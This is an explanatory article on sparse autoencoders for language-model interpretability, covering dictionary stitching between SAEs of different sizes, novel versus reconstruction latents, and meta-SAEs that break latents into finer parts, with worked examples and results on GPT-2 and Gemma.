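# Meta-autoencoders, dictionary stitching and the search for canonical units in sparse dictionaries

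## What is a sparse dictionary, and what would make its entries basic units?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list, called the dictionary. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, a field of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by examining its internal computations. Such explanations need basic units, much as chemistry needs elements, and in 2023 some researchers hoped that dictionary entries would be those units. Researchers still dispute whether they are, or could be.

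### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a succession of long lists of numbers for each one. Such a list is an activation vector, or simply an activation. In a transformer, the architecture behind current chatbots, the most important one is the residual stream. Each layer reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a running sum:

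$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector that initially represents the token. The attention modules mostly move information between token positions, and the MLPs, which are blocks of simple units called neurons, mostly transform the information at a single position.

The neuron was the obvious first candidate for a basic unit. Some neurons have a plain meaning, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. The one-layer language model trained for that study has a neuron that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

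One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. A feature here is a property of the input that the model represents. Superposition works only if features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from any given input, so that overlapping combinations seldom interfere with each other. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in tiny networks. They expected it to occur in real models too, but were much less sure that the finer geometry they had seen would.

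Superposition may not be the only reason neurons respond to several features, as a small calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows. Their example has one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three options, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires on both A and B, the network always guesses between two options, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even without superposition. This result, together with failed attempts to train networks whose neurons each respond to one feature, persuaded the team to leave the network unchanged and look for better units in its activations after training.

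They looked for directions in activation space. A direction is any weighted combination of neurons, so a single neuron is a special case. One of the directions they found corresponds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data, but 81% of the tokens on which this direction is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. At least 27 neurons contribute appreciably to it. When the team searched for neurons with Arabic among the 20 examples that activate them most, they found only one, and it had a single Arabic example. Someone inspecting the model one neuron at a time would therefore have missed this direction.

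### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked backwards from superposition to find such directions without knowing them in advance. If features are sparse, one can search for a set of directions that can rebuild every activation using only a few directions at a time. Statisticians and neuroscientists already knew this problem as sparse dictionary learning. It is hard because one must recover a long vector from a short one, which would be impossible if the long vector were not mostly zeros. Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE as a rough approximation that needed little compute. They could train it on 8 billion activations, and they worried that a more powerful method might find features that the model itself cannot access.

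An SAE has two steps. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, the encoder turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ numbers into a vector $\mathbf{f}$ with $m$ numbers, and the decoder turns $\mathbf{f}$ back into an approximation of $\mathbf{x}$:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$$

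The matrices $\mathbf{W}$ and the offsets $\mathbf{b}$ are learned during training. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values, and in some designs small positive ones, to zero. Each of the $m$ positions in $\mathbf{f}$ is a latent, one entry of the dictionary. A latent is active when its value is above zero, and then adds its decoder direction (its column of $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}$), multiplied by that value, to the reconstruction. Much of the literature also calls latents "features", which assumes that they match something the model represents. A latent is part of the SAE, and it may not match anything the model represents.

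Training minimises a loss with two main terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the use of many latents, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. The first two terms conflict because, for a dictionary of fixed size, a closer reconstruction generally takes more latents. Some designs add a third term to revive latents that have stopped activating.

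Of the several ways to enforce sparsity, two matter for the experiments on basic units. One is the L1 penalty, which sets $S$ to the sum of the latents' values. Training can reduce this sum smoothly, which it can't do with a count of active latents. But the penalty also shrinks the values of latents that should be active, which makes the reconstruction worse.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced the BatchTopK rule, which uses no sparsity penalty. In a batch of $b$ inputs, the rule keeps the $b \times k$ largest latent values and sets the rest to zero, so one input may use more than $k$ latents and another fewer. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the batch rule.

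A made-up example shows the arithmetic. Let the activation have three numbers, $\mathbf{x} = (3.2,\ 2.6,\ 3.3)$, and let the dictionary have four latents with these decoder directions:

- $\mathbf{d}_1 = (1,\ 0,\ 0)$
- $\mathbf{d}_2 = (0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$
- $\mathbf{d}_3 = (0,\ 0.8,\ -0.6)$
- $\mathbf{d}_4 = (-0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0)$

Suppose that the encoder multiplies $\mathbf{x}$ by each direction, subtracts 0.2 and replaces negative results with zero. The four products are 3.2, 4.2, 0.1 and −1.0, so the latents' values are 3, 4, 0 and 0. With the decoder offset at zero, the reconstruction is

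$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = 3\,\mathbf{d}_1 + 4\,\mathbf{d}_2 = (3.0,\ 2.4,\ 3.2)$$

The SAE rebuilds the activation from two latents, with errors of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 in the three positions. The squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.09. The L1 penalty on this input is 3 + 4 = 7, so with $\lambda = 0.01$ the total loss is 0.09 + 0.01 × 7 = 0.16.

### How researchers measure a dictionary

Dictionary size, or width, is the number of latents. The example has four, and the dictionaries in the experiments have from hundreds to many thousands. L0 is the number of active latents, averaged over many inputs, and is 2 in the example. The number of active latents can vary widely between inputs. Bussmann and colleagues found that one BatchTopK dictionary used a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others.

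Reconstruction error, usually called MSE, is the squared distance in the loss above, averaged over inputs. It depends on the scale of the activations, so it can't be used to compare models. Variance explained avoids this problem by comparing the SAE's error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an MSE of 20 and the SAE gives an MSE of 3, the SAE explains 85% of the variance.

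Cosine similarity compares two directions rather than two reconstructions. It is the product of two vectors divided by their lengths,

$$\cos(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

and runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite). In the example $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_2$ have a similarity of 0, and $\mathbf{d}_3$ and $\mathbf{d}_4$ one of 0.48. Researchers use it to ask whether a latent in one dictionary has a counterpart in another.

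Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with the same sparsity penalty throughout. Five of them show the pattern:

| Dictionary size | L0 | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The largest dictionary has 128 times as many latents as the smallest and 58% lower error, while the number of latents active at once hardly changes after the second row. The gains shrink with each step, but the error is still falling at the end of the table, so these results don't show a size at which the dictionary is complete.

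### Three conditions for a basic unit

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. A set can fail any one of these conditions without failing the others, and testing each condition requires a different kind of evidence.

A set is unique if there is only one such set. Finding two dictionaries with different entries, trained on the same activations and equally good by the measures above, would count against uniqueness. In a related comparison in 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained two transformers that differed only in their random starting point, fitted a dictionary to each, and matched every latent in the first with the most similar latent in the second. The median correlation was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons. The dictionaries matched more closely than the neurons did, but far from perfectly, and because the two models themselves differ, it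 is hard to say how much of the mismatch comes from the dictionaries.

Mathematicians can prove that a sparse code is unique under certain conditions, for instance that no two directions in the dictionary are too similar. But according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries that SAEs learn meet such conditions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a trained SAE gives evidence of a sparse basis that reconstructs its training data well, but that neither this nor the readability of its latents shows that the basis is unique.

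A complete set of units contains every feature needed to explain the model. Reconstruction error is only weak evidence that a dictionary is incomplete, since the dictionary could lack features or represent the features it has inaccurately. The evidence is stronger if adding a latent from another dictionary lowers the error. Leask and colleagues ran this test, which they call stitching, and concluded that their smaller dictionaries were incomplete.

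An atomic unit is one that does not divide into simpler meaningful parts. The parts must be meaningful because any vector can be written as a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways. A latent whose direction is close to the sum of a few others, each with an intelligible role, would be evidence against atomicity. Leask and colleagues report finding many such latents by training a second autoencoder (a meta-SAE) on the decoder directions of the first.

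A latent can be monosemantic, which means having one clear meaning, without being atomic. Imagine a latent that is active only on red triangles. Its meaning is obvious from the inputs that activate it, and it passes every test of monosemanticity. But if the model has separate directions for "red" and "triangle", the latent is a compound of the two, and finding this out requires looking at other directions as well. English is also an unreliable guide to which latents are compounds. Barez and colleagues point out that a network may use concepts for which people have no name, so a latent that English cannot break down might still have parts, and one that English breaks down easily might be a single unit in the model.

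### The hope of "true features" and the latent that split

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents on the activations of the 512 neurons in their one-layer model. As the dictionaries grew, broad latents gave way to groups of narrower ones with similar directions, which the team named feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give the schematic example of a "math" latent that splits into "algebra" and "geometry". They also found that latents that look monosemantic can fail to activate on inputs where they should.

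The 2023 paper's best-known example is base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters, digits and a couple of symbols. The dictionary with 512 latents had one base64 latent, which was active on apparently every token of such strings. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three instead. The first responded mainly to letters. The second responded mainly to digits and made another digit less likely as the next token, which makes sense because the model's tokeniser would normally have merged two neighbouring digits into one token. The third was puzzling until the team noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. It was responding to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. The dictionary with 16,384 latents had many more base64 latents.

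The team optimistically conjectured that there is "some idealized set of features" that the method would return if the dictionary could be as large as one liked, and they called these the "true features". On this view, a latent in a small dictionary stands for a cluster of true features that lie close together, and splitting occurs because a larger dictionary can represent them in finer detail. If that is right, the exact size of the dictionary matters less than one might fear.

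The same paper contains reasons for doubt. When the team traced latents for mathematical and scientific text from one dictionary size to the next, they found that latents merged as well as split, so they did not form a tree. One would not expect merging if each step only divided the units of the step before. The team also acknowledged that some features might be continuous families with no unique description as a finite list of directions, and that the "correct number of features" might not be a well-posed question.

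The base64 case fits either reading. Three latents may be closer to the truth than one, or the splitting may continue with no natural end. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) defends the optimistic reading. It sets out conditions under which even undersized dictionaries recover atoms, and predicts that features found in small SAEs persist in larger ones. A base64 latent that gives way to three others looks, at first sight, like a counterexample.

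## What does a larger dictionary learn that a smaller one lacks?

When the base64 latent split, the larger dictionaries described in more detail something the smallest one already covered. By contrast, Leask and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet in which a larger dictionary had latents for some chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent. Elements that come up often in text almost always had their own latent while rare ones did not, and larger dictionaries covered rarer concepts.

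A smaller dictionary is coarse but complete if a larger one only splits its latents into finer ones, but incomplete if the larger one also learns latents with no counterpart in it. Leask and colleagues devised stitching to test which happens.

### How to move a latent

Stitching works because an SAE's reconstruction is a sum with one term per latent, so the method can add or remove individual terms. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, each latent's value depends only on the activation and the latent's own encoder weights, so adding or removing other latents doesn't change it. Latents can also move from one dictionary to the other without conversion, because both dictionaries reconstruct the same activations.

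Take a set $A$ of latents from the smaller SAE ($S$) and a set $B$ from the larger one ($L$), and write $\mathbf{d}_i$ for the decoder direction of latent $i$ and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ for its value on the activation $\mathbf{x}$. The stitched reconstruction is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \alpha\,\mathbf{b}_S + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{b}_L + \sum_{i \in A} f^S_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}^S_i + \sum_{j \in B} f^L_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}^L_j, \qquad \alpha = \frac{|A|}{|A|+|B|}$$

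The two SAEs have separate decoder offsets, $\mathbf{b}_S$ and $\mathbf{b}_L$, and the formula averages them, weighted by the number of latents from each SAE. The weighting matters little, since across the dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained, the offsets had a cosine similarity of at least 0.997 and differed in length by less than 0.1%, and swapping them hardly changed the error.

A little algebra shows when a transplanted latent helps. Let $\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ be the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild, and let the new latent have value $v$ and a direction $\mathbf{d}$ of length 1. Adding it changes the squared error by

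$$\|\mathbf{r} - v\mathbf{d}\|^2 - \|\mathbf{r}\|^2 = v^2 - 2v\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{r})$$

This is negative when $\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{r} > v/2$, so the latent lowers the error on an input if the unexplained part contains more than half of what the latent adds.

For the activation $(3.2,\ 2.6,\ 3.3)$ from the earlier example, a small dictionary with only the first latent, $\mathbf{d}_1$, at value 3 leaves $(0.2,\ 2.6,\ 3.3)$ unexplained, a squared error of 17.69. Adding $\mathbf{d}_2$ with value 4 cuts the error to 0.09. Adding a second copy of $\mathbf{d}_1$ instead raises it to 25.49, because the reconstruction then includes the same contribution twice.

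Leask and colleagues divide the larger SAE's latents into two kinds, based on what happens when each is added to the smaller SAE. A novel latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, so adding it improves the reconstruction. A reconstruction latent repeats information that the smaller SAE already has, so adding it makes the reconstruction worse unless the latents that already carry that information are removed.

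### Sorting latents by their closest match

It is easy to add latents one at a time and measure the effect, but there are far too many combinations to test them all. Leask and colleagues therefore sort latents by a rule of thumb. They compare the decoder direction of each latent in the larger SAE with every decoder direction in the smaller one, keep the highest cosine similarity, and call the latent novel if

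$$\max_{j}\ \cos\!\left(\mathbf{d}^L_i,\ \mathbf{d}^S_j\right) < \theta$$

Otherwise it is a reconstruction latent. The threshold $\theta$ is 0.7 for the GPT-2 dictionaries and 0.4 for a pair trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.

Bussmann and Leask first described the method in a July 2024 blog post, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*. They use decoder directions because the decoder determines what a latent contributes, whereas training also shapes the encoder to avoid interference from other latents. They describe the threshold of 0.7 as somewhat arbitrary. It is close to the cosine similarity above which most added latents raise the error instead of lowering it, and to $1/\sqrt{2}$, the cosine of a 45-degree angle. The right value for Gemma was much lower, so what counts as "novel" depends on a threshold that has to be set for each model.

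Comparing directions also takes less computation than checking how often two latents are active on the same text, which is how Bricken and colleagues matched latents in 2023. The two measures agree fairly well in the range that matters, above a decoder similarity of 0.5, where one accounts for 87% of the variance in the other.

Two latents from the GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 entries show the extremes of similarity to latents in the dictionary with 768 entries. One is active on the word "with" and has a nearly identical counterpart in the smaller dictionary, at a cosine similarity of 0.99. The other is active on the phrase "make sure", for which the smaller dictionary has no latent. The most similar latents there are one for "suggest", "note" and "report" (0.352), one for "surely", "no doubt" and "probably" (0.301) and one for "protect", "security" and "privacy" (0.299). These similarities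 are well above chance, since two random directions in the 768-dimensional space of GPT-2 Small typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero.

Leask and colleagues then compared the error of both dictionaries on inputs where the "make sure" latent is active and on inputs where it is not:

| Dictionary size | MSE, latent inactive | MSE, latent active | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 2.225 | 2.518 | 0.293 |
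| 768 | 2.703 | 3.292 | 0.589 |

The smaller dictionary reconstructs inputs less accurately everywhere, but its disadvantage grows from 0.48 to 0.77 on "make sure" inputs. Both dictionaries reconstruct those inputs less accurately than average. Averaging over all the novel latents in the larger dictionary gave a similar pattern. This comparison shows only a correlation, because the smaller dictionary may also lack latents for other things that tend to occur in the same sentences. Adding the latent to the smaller dictionary and measuring the error is a more direct test.

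### Swapping groups of latents

Reconstruction latents have to replace latents in the smaller SAE, and the difficulty is deciding which ones. Leask and colleagues build a graph that connects a latent in the smaller SAE to a latent in the larger one if their similarity is above the threshold. They then swap each connected cluster as a unit, taking out its smaller-SAE latents and putting in its larger-SAE latents.

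Suppose a latent $s_1$ in the smaller dictionary is connected to $l_1$ and $l_2$ in the larger one, and $l_2$ is also connected to $s_2$ in the smaller one. Replacing $s_1$ with $l_1$ and $l_2$ while leaving $s_2$ in place would count part of $s_2$'s information twice, so $s_1$ and $s_2$ have to be removed together.

The simplest clusters have one latent from each dictionary. Others have one latent from the smaller dictionary and several from the larger one, which is feature splitting. In some clusters, a latent from the larger dictionary is close to several from the smaller one. These clusters led Leask and colleagues to suspect composition and build the meta-SAE.

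A reader of the 2024 post asked whether the narrower latents produced by a split are alternatives, with only one active at a time, or are active in mixtures, as red, green and blue light combine to give other colours. The reader suggested testing this on the days of the week, and predicted that a single latent for them would split into three and then into seven.

Bussmann and Leask replied with a preliminary comparison of dictionaries with 768 and 49,152 entries, the largest step in size they looked at. The smaller dictionary has one weekday latent, and its direction is close to the average of the directions of the larger dictionary's single-day latents. The larger dictionary has seven latents that are each active on only one day, but it also has three that are active on several days.

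### From 768 latents to 1,536

The main experiment used all eight GPT-2 SAEs, which reconstruct the residual stream at layer 8 of the model's 12 layers. Leask and colleagues trained each SAE on 300 million tokens of web text and doubled the dictionary size from one SAE to the next. To check that the results were not specific to GPT-2 or to their own training, they also stitched two SAEs that reconstruct layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, taken from the openly available Gemma Scope collection.

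| Dictionary | L0 | MSE | Fall in MSE from the previous size | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | | 91.5% |
| GPT-2, 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 0.50 | 94.2% |
| GPT-2, 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 0.33 | 95.5% |
| GPT-2, 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 0.26 | 96.5% |
| GPT-2, 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 0.17 | 97.1% |
| GPT-2, 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 0.13 | 97.5% |
| GPT-2, 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 0.12 | 97.8% |
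| GPT-2, 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 0.07 | 98.0% |
| Gemma, 16,384 | 43.4 | 1.72 | | 98.3% |
| Gemma, 32,768 | 41.5 | 1.59 | 0.13 | 98.5% |

The last column shows how well the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation, on a scale from 0% (activation removed) to 100% (activation unchanged). The larger dictionaries do better on this measure too, so at least some of what they add matters to the model's predictions. The stitching experiments measured only reconstruction error and L0.

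The first step, from 768 latents to 1,536, is the one with the fullest published figures. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 have no match above 0.7 in the smaller dictionary, which is 43%. (The summary of the 2024 post gives about 35% without saying how it arrived at that figure.) Bussmann and Leask added each of the 1,536 latents to the smaller SAE on its own and recorded whether the error fell:

| | Error falls | Error rises | Total |
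|---|---|---|---|
| Novel latents | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| Reconstruction latents | 281 | 598 | 879 |

Adding all 657 novel latents to the 768-entry dictionary cut its error by almost 10%, from 2.72 to about 2.45. The errors of the two original dictionaries differ by 0.50, so the novel latents close roughly half of the gap and the rest has to come from the swaps.

The novel latents also make the code less sparse. Bussmann and Leask report an L0 of 53.1 for a stitched dictionary with 1,425 latents, which is exactly 768 plus 657. They had retrained that dictionary's decoder, but they left its encoder alone, so the number of active latents is the same as in the plain stitched version. The whole step then looks like this:

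| Stage | Latents | L0 | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller dictionary | 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| After adding the novel latents | 1,425 | 53.1 | about 2.45 |
| After all the swaps (the larger dictionary) | 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |

The larger dictionary has 39.5 active latents per input. About 18 of these are novel latents, which leaves about 22 from its 879 reconstruction latents. Those 879 replace the smaller dictionary's 768 latents, of which 35 were active per input. The average replacement is active on about 2.5% of tokens, compared with 4.6% for the average latent it replaces, as we would expect if the replacements are narrower versions of the originals.

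Leask and colleagues repeated the same two-phase process for three more doublings of dictionary size, up to 12,288 latents, and on Gemma from 16,384 to 32,768. Bussmann and Leask had also obtained similar results with two dictionaries trained on Pythia-410M, another small language model.

### Do the swaps raise or lower the error?

Leask and colleagues give two accounts of how swapping affects reconstruction. They write in the caption to their chart of the path that both phases improve reconstruction on average, but in an appendix caption that swapping generally increases the MSE, though it almost always lowers L0. Bussmann and Leask also report in the 2024 post that most swaps individually raise the error. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2024) make the strongest claim of improvement in *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes*, a workshop paper that came between the post and the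 later paper. They describe the error there as "monotonically decreasing" along the path.

Once every group has been swapped and any unmatched latents from the smaller SAE have been removed, the stitched dictionary is the larger SAE, which has an error of 2.22. The error before the swaps was about 2.45, so the swaps together must lower it by about 0.23.

Most swaps could still raise the error individually. A few large improvements can outweigh many small losses, and the appendix chart leaves out the outliers. The order of the swaps probably matters as well. The larger SAE's latents were trained to work together, so a group swapped into the small dictionary alone lacks the latents it was trained with, while a group swapped in after all the novel latents has more of them. Under either explanation, the average can improve even though the typical swap does harm. The workshop paper's claim is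 the hardest to reconcile with the appendix, unless "monotonically" refers to the smooth overall trend.

A larger dictionary gets much of its added accuracy from describing more precisely what the smaller one already represents. In the step from 768 to 1,536 latents, reconstruction latents account for about half of the fall in error. This differs from Bussmann and Leask's summary, in which novel latents mostly reduce the error and reconstruction latents mostly reduce the sparsity penalty.

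### How strong is the evidence for gaps?

The conclusion that small dictionaries are incomplete depends on the novel latents supplying something new. The cosine rule is an imperfect proxy for this. Adding a latent classified as novel lowers the error 96% of the time, but adding one classified as a reconstruction latent raises the error only 68% of the time.

Leask and colleagues also plot an ROC curve, which shows how many helpful latents the rule catches and how many harmful ones it lets through at every possible threshold. By the 2024 counts, a threshold of 0.7 catches 628 of the 909 helpful latents (69%) and lets through 29 of the 627 harmful ones (5%). The rule is cautious at this threshold and, if anything, undercounts the latents that would improve the smaller dictionary.

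The rule can also err in the other direction, because it looks for one close match at a time. An equal blend of three small-dictionary latents at right angles to each other has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58, with each of them, so the rule calls it novel even though the small dictionary already contains all of it. An equal blend of two scores 0.707 and just avoids this. Measuring the effect of adding each latent gives some protection against this mistake, since adding a blend of things that the small SAE already rebuilds well would raise the reconstruction error, and only 29 novel latents did that.

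The new latents probably do more than make up for the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes. An exact duplicate could lower the error by adding to a value that was too small. But by the condition derived above, if both SAEs lose the same share of the true value, a duplicate helps only when that share is more than a third. Shrinkage that large across hundreds of latents seems unlikely, though smaller amounts may have changed the result in some borderline cases.

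A commenter on the 2024 post raised a different objection, that error and L0 should be judged together because a run that improves one at the expense of the other is easy to misread. Adding the novel latents lowered the error but raised L0 from 35 to 53, and an SAE trained with a weaker sparsity penalty would also have more active latents and a lower error.

The objection is most serious for the post's practical proposal. Bussmann and Leask built "Frankenstein SAEs" by collecting the novel latents from SAEs of increasing size and retraining the decoder. One with about 40,000 latents had a lower error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. But a Frankenstein SAE with 10,485 latents already had an L0 of 109.7, against 43.9 for the ordinary SAE with 12,288, which they acknowledge makes the comparison hard to interpret. The objection is weaker on the question of gaps. Adding reconstruction latents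 also raises L0 but usually makes the error worse, so a higher L0 alone does not explain the improvement from novel latents.

Another commenter blamed the encoder. Finding the best sparse combination of directions for a given input is a hard problem, and the SAE has to solve it in a single step. Some of the small SAE's error may come from using the wrong combination of directions it already has. Stitching can't rule this out, because a transplanted latent includes its encoder weights as well as its direction.

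There is evidence that such errors can be large. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on synthetic data with a known correct dictionary, then kept each learned dictionary fixed and recalculated the best values for every input. For one SAE with an L1 penalty and about 3,000 latents, this raised the variance explained from 66% to 89%. How far the result carries over to GPT-2 is unknown, but it means that a fall in error after stitching can't be attributed to missing directions alone. Repeating the 768-to-1,536 step with recalculated values would separate the effect of missing directions from that of inaccurate values.

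Even if every novel latent fills a real gap, the experiment shows only that the smaller dictionary in each pair is incomplete. It cannot test the largest dictionary, because there is no larger one to compare it with. The last doubling reduced the error by 0.07. If the reductions kept shrinking at their average rate so far, the error would level off a little below 1. This is a rough extrapolation from seven steps, and it would not show whether the remaining error came from missing latents, the sparsity penalty or the encoder.

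Leask and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two models and no very large SAEs. In the chemical-element results, each larger dictionary represented rarer concepts, which suggests that gaps persist well beyond GPT-2 scale but doesn't prove that they never close. Whether latents persist as dictionaries grow further is a separate dispute.

### Dictionaries of the same size

A latent might lack a match because of chance in training rather than dictionary size. One reader of the 2024 post suggested checking this by stitching SAEs of equal size trained from different random seeds. Leask and colleagues did so with GPT-2 dictionaries of 3,072 latents, and 94% of the latents had a match above 0.7. When they compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents, 57% of the larger dictionary's latents had a match. If about 6% of latents go unmatched by chance, chance would explain roughly 90 of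 the 657 novel latents, and size would explain the rest.

The 94% is also the experiment's best evidence that dictionaries might be unique, but later work suggests that this figure depends on the set-up. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) found that dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features between seeds. They attribute the higher GPT-2 figures to smaller dictionaries and to the L1 penalty, which gave more stable results than the TopK rule. Choi and colleagues replaced the encoder with a separate calculation for each input, which raised the similarity of dictionaries across seeds by 17.6% over the average of six SAE designs.

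## Can a dictionary's latents be broken down into finer ones?

After their stitching experiments, Leask and colleagues suspected composition, in which one latent represents several features that occur together. Feature splitting doesn't explain why some latents are close to several latents in a smaller dictionary, because a latent that split off from a broader one should mainly resemble that broader latent.

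A made-up example shows how composition would appear in a dictionary. Suppose a model has one direction for each of three colours and three shapes, all at right angles to one another, and a dictionary has nine latents, one for each coloured shape. The "blue square" latent's direction lies halfway between "blue" and "square", with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each. "Blue circle" and "blue triangle" are equally close to "blue". The nine latents may look like separate units, but each can be rebuilt from two of the six colour and shape directions.

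One could find the six parts from the nine directions alone by searching for a short list of vectors from which each direction can be rebuilt using only a few. A sparse autoencoder solves this problem for activations, so Leask and colleagues used a second one, the meta-SAE, for decoder directions. The entries of its dictionary are called meta-latents.

### An autoencoder trained on a dictionary

The meta-SAE is trained only on the decoder directions of the GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents, one list of 768 numbers per latent. It receives no text or activations, so it has no information about when or how often a latent is active.

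Write $\mathbf{d}_i$ for the decoder direction of latent $i$. The meta-SAE computes

$$\mathbf{g}_i = \text{BatchTopK}(\mathbf{V}^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{c}^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{d}}_i = \mathbf{V}^{\text{dec}}\mathbf{g}_i + \mathbf{c}^{\text{dec}}$$

and training minimises $\|\mathbf{d}_i - \hat{\mathbf{d}}_i\|^2$ over all the latents. Column $k$ of $\mathbf{V}^{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $\mathbf{m}_k$ of meta-latent $k$, and $g_{ik}$ is the strength of that meta-latent in latent $i$.

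The meta-latents have directions in the same 768-dimensional space as the activations, so they can stand in for the original latents in a reconstruction. Leaving out the meta-SAE's offset, this gives

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} \approx \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x}) \sum_k g_{ik}\,\mathbf{m}_k$$

About 42 of this dictionary's latents are active on an average input. If each of them breaks down into four meta-latents, describing one activation with meta-latents takes up to 170 terms instead of 42. The compound latents use fewer terms, which is roughly why training for sparsity produces them.

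The meta-SAE has 2,304 meta-latents, about 5% of the number of directions it has to reconstruct. Levinson (2026) points out in *MetaSAEs* that a meta-SAE so much smaller than its training set can't memorise individual directions and must find ones that many latents share. About four meta-latents are active per latent, so the average meta-latent is active on about 85 latents.

The size of the meta-SAE affects the result. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues introduced the method in an August 2024 blog post, *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, where they note that a meta-SAE as large as the original dictionary would learn the same latents again. They chose their settings for a mixture of good reconstruction and readable meta-latents, after what they call limited experimentation.

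The BatchTopK rule suits this task because it lets the number of active latents vary between inputs, and nobody knows in advance how many parts a latent has. Leask and colleagues wrote in the version of their paper submitted for review that they expected this number to be small and to vary. The TopK rule gives every latent the same number of parts, and designs with a sparsity penalty perform poorly when so few latents are active at once.

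The two accounts of the experiment describe different training runs. Bussmann and colleagues trained for 2,000 batches of 16,384 directions, or about 667 passes through the data. Leask and colleagues report 2,000 passes in batches of 4,096, which is three times as many passes and twelve times as many updates. Both break the Einstein latent into the same six parts, apart from small changes of wording. But the strengths of those parts come from the post and the overall accuracy comes from the paper, so the two sets of figures may come from different trained networks.

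Overall, the meta-autoencoder explains 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions. If the directions have length 1 and their average is close to zero, a typical latent's reconstruction has a cosine of about 0.74 with the original. This is just above the 0.7 threshold used in the stitching experiments to decide whether two GPT-2 latents match.

In 768 dimensions, the best four of 2,304 random meta-latents would explain roughly 5% of a random direction. A meta-SAE that used all its latents to memorise directions would reproduce 2,304 of them perfectly, which is another 5% of the total. The actual meta-SAE explained several times more than both together, so the latents of the large dictionary share a lot of structure. The result doesn't seem peculiar to this dictionary. Meta-SAEs in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also explained 55% of the variance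 in a large dictionary trained with the BatchTopK rule, although they were a quarter of the size of that dictionary.

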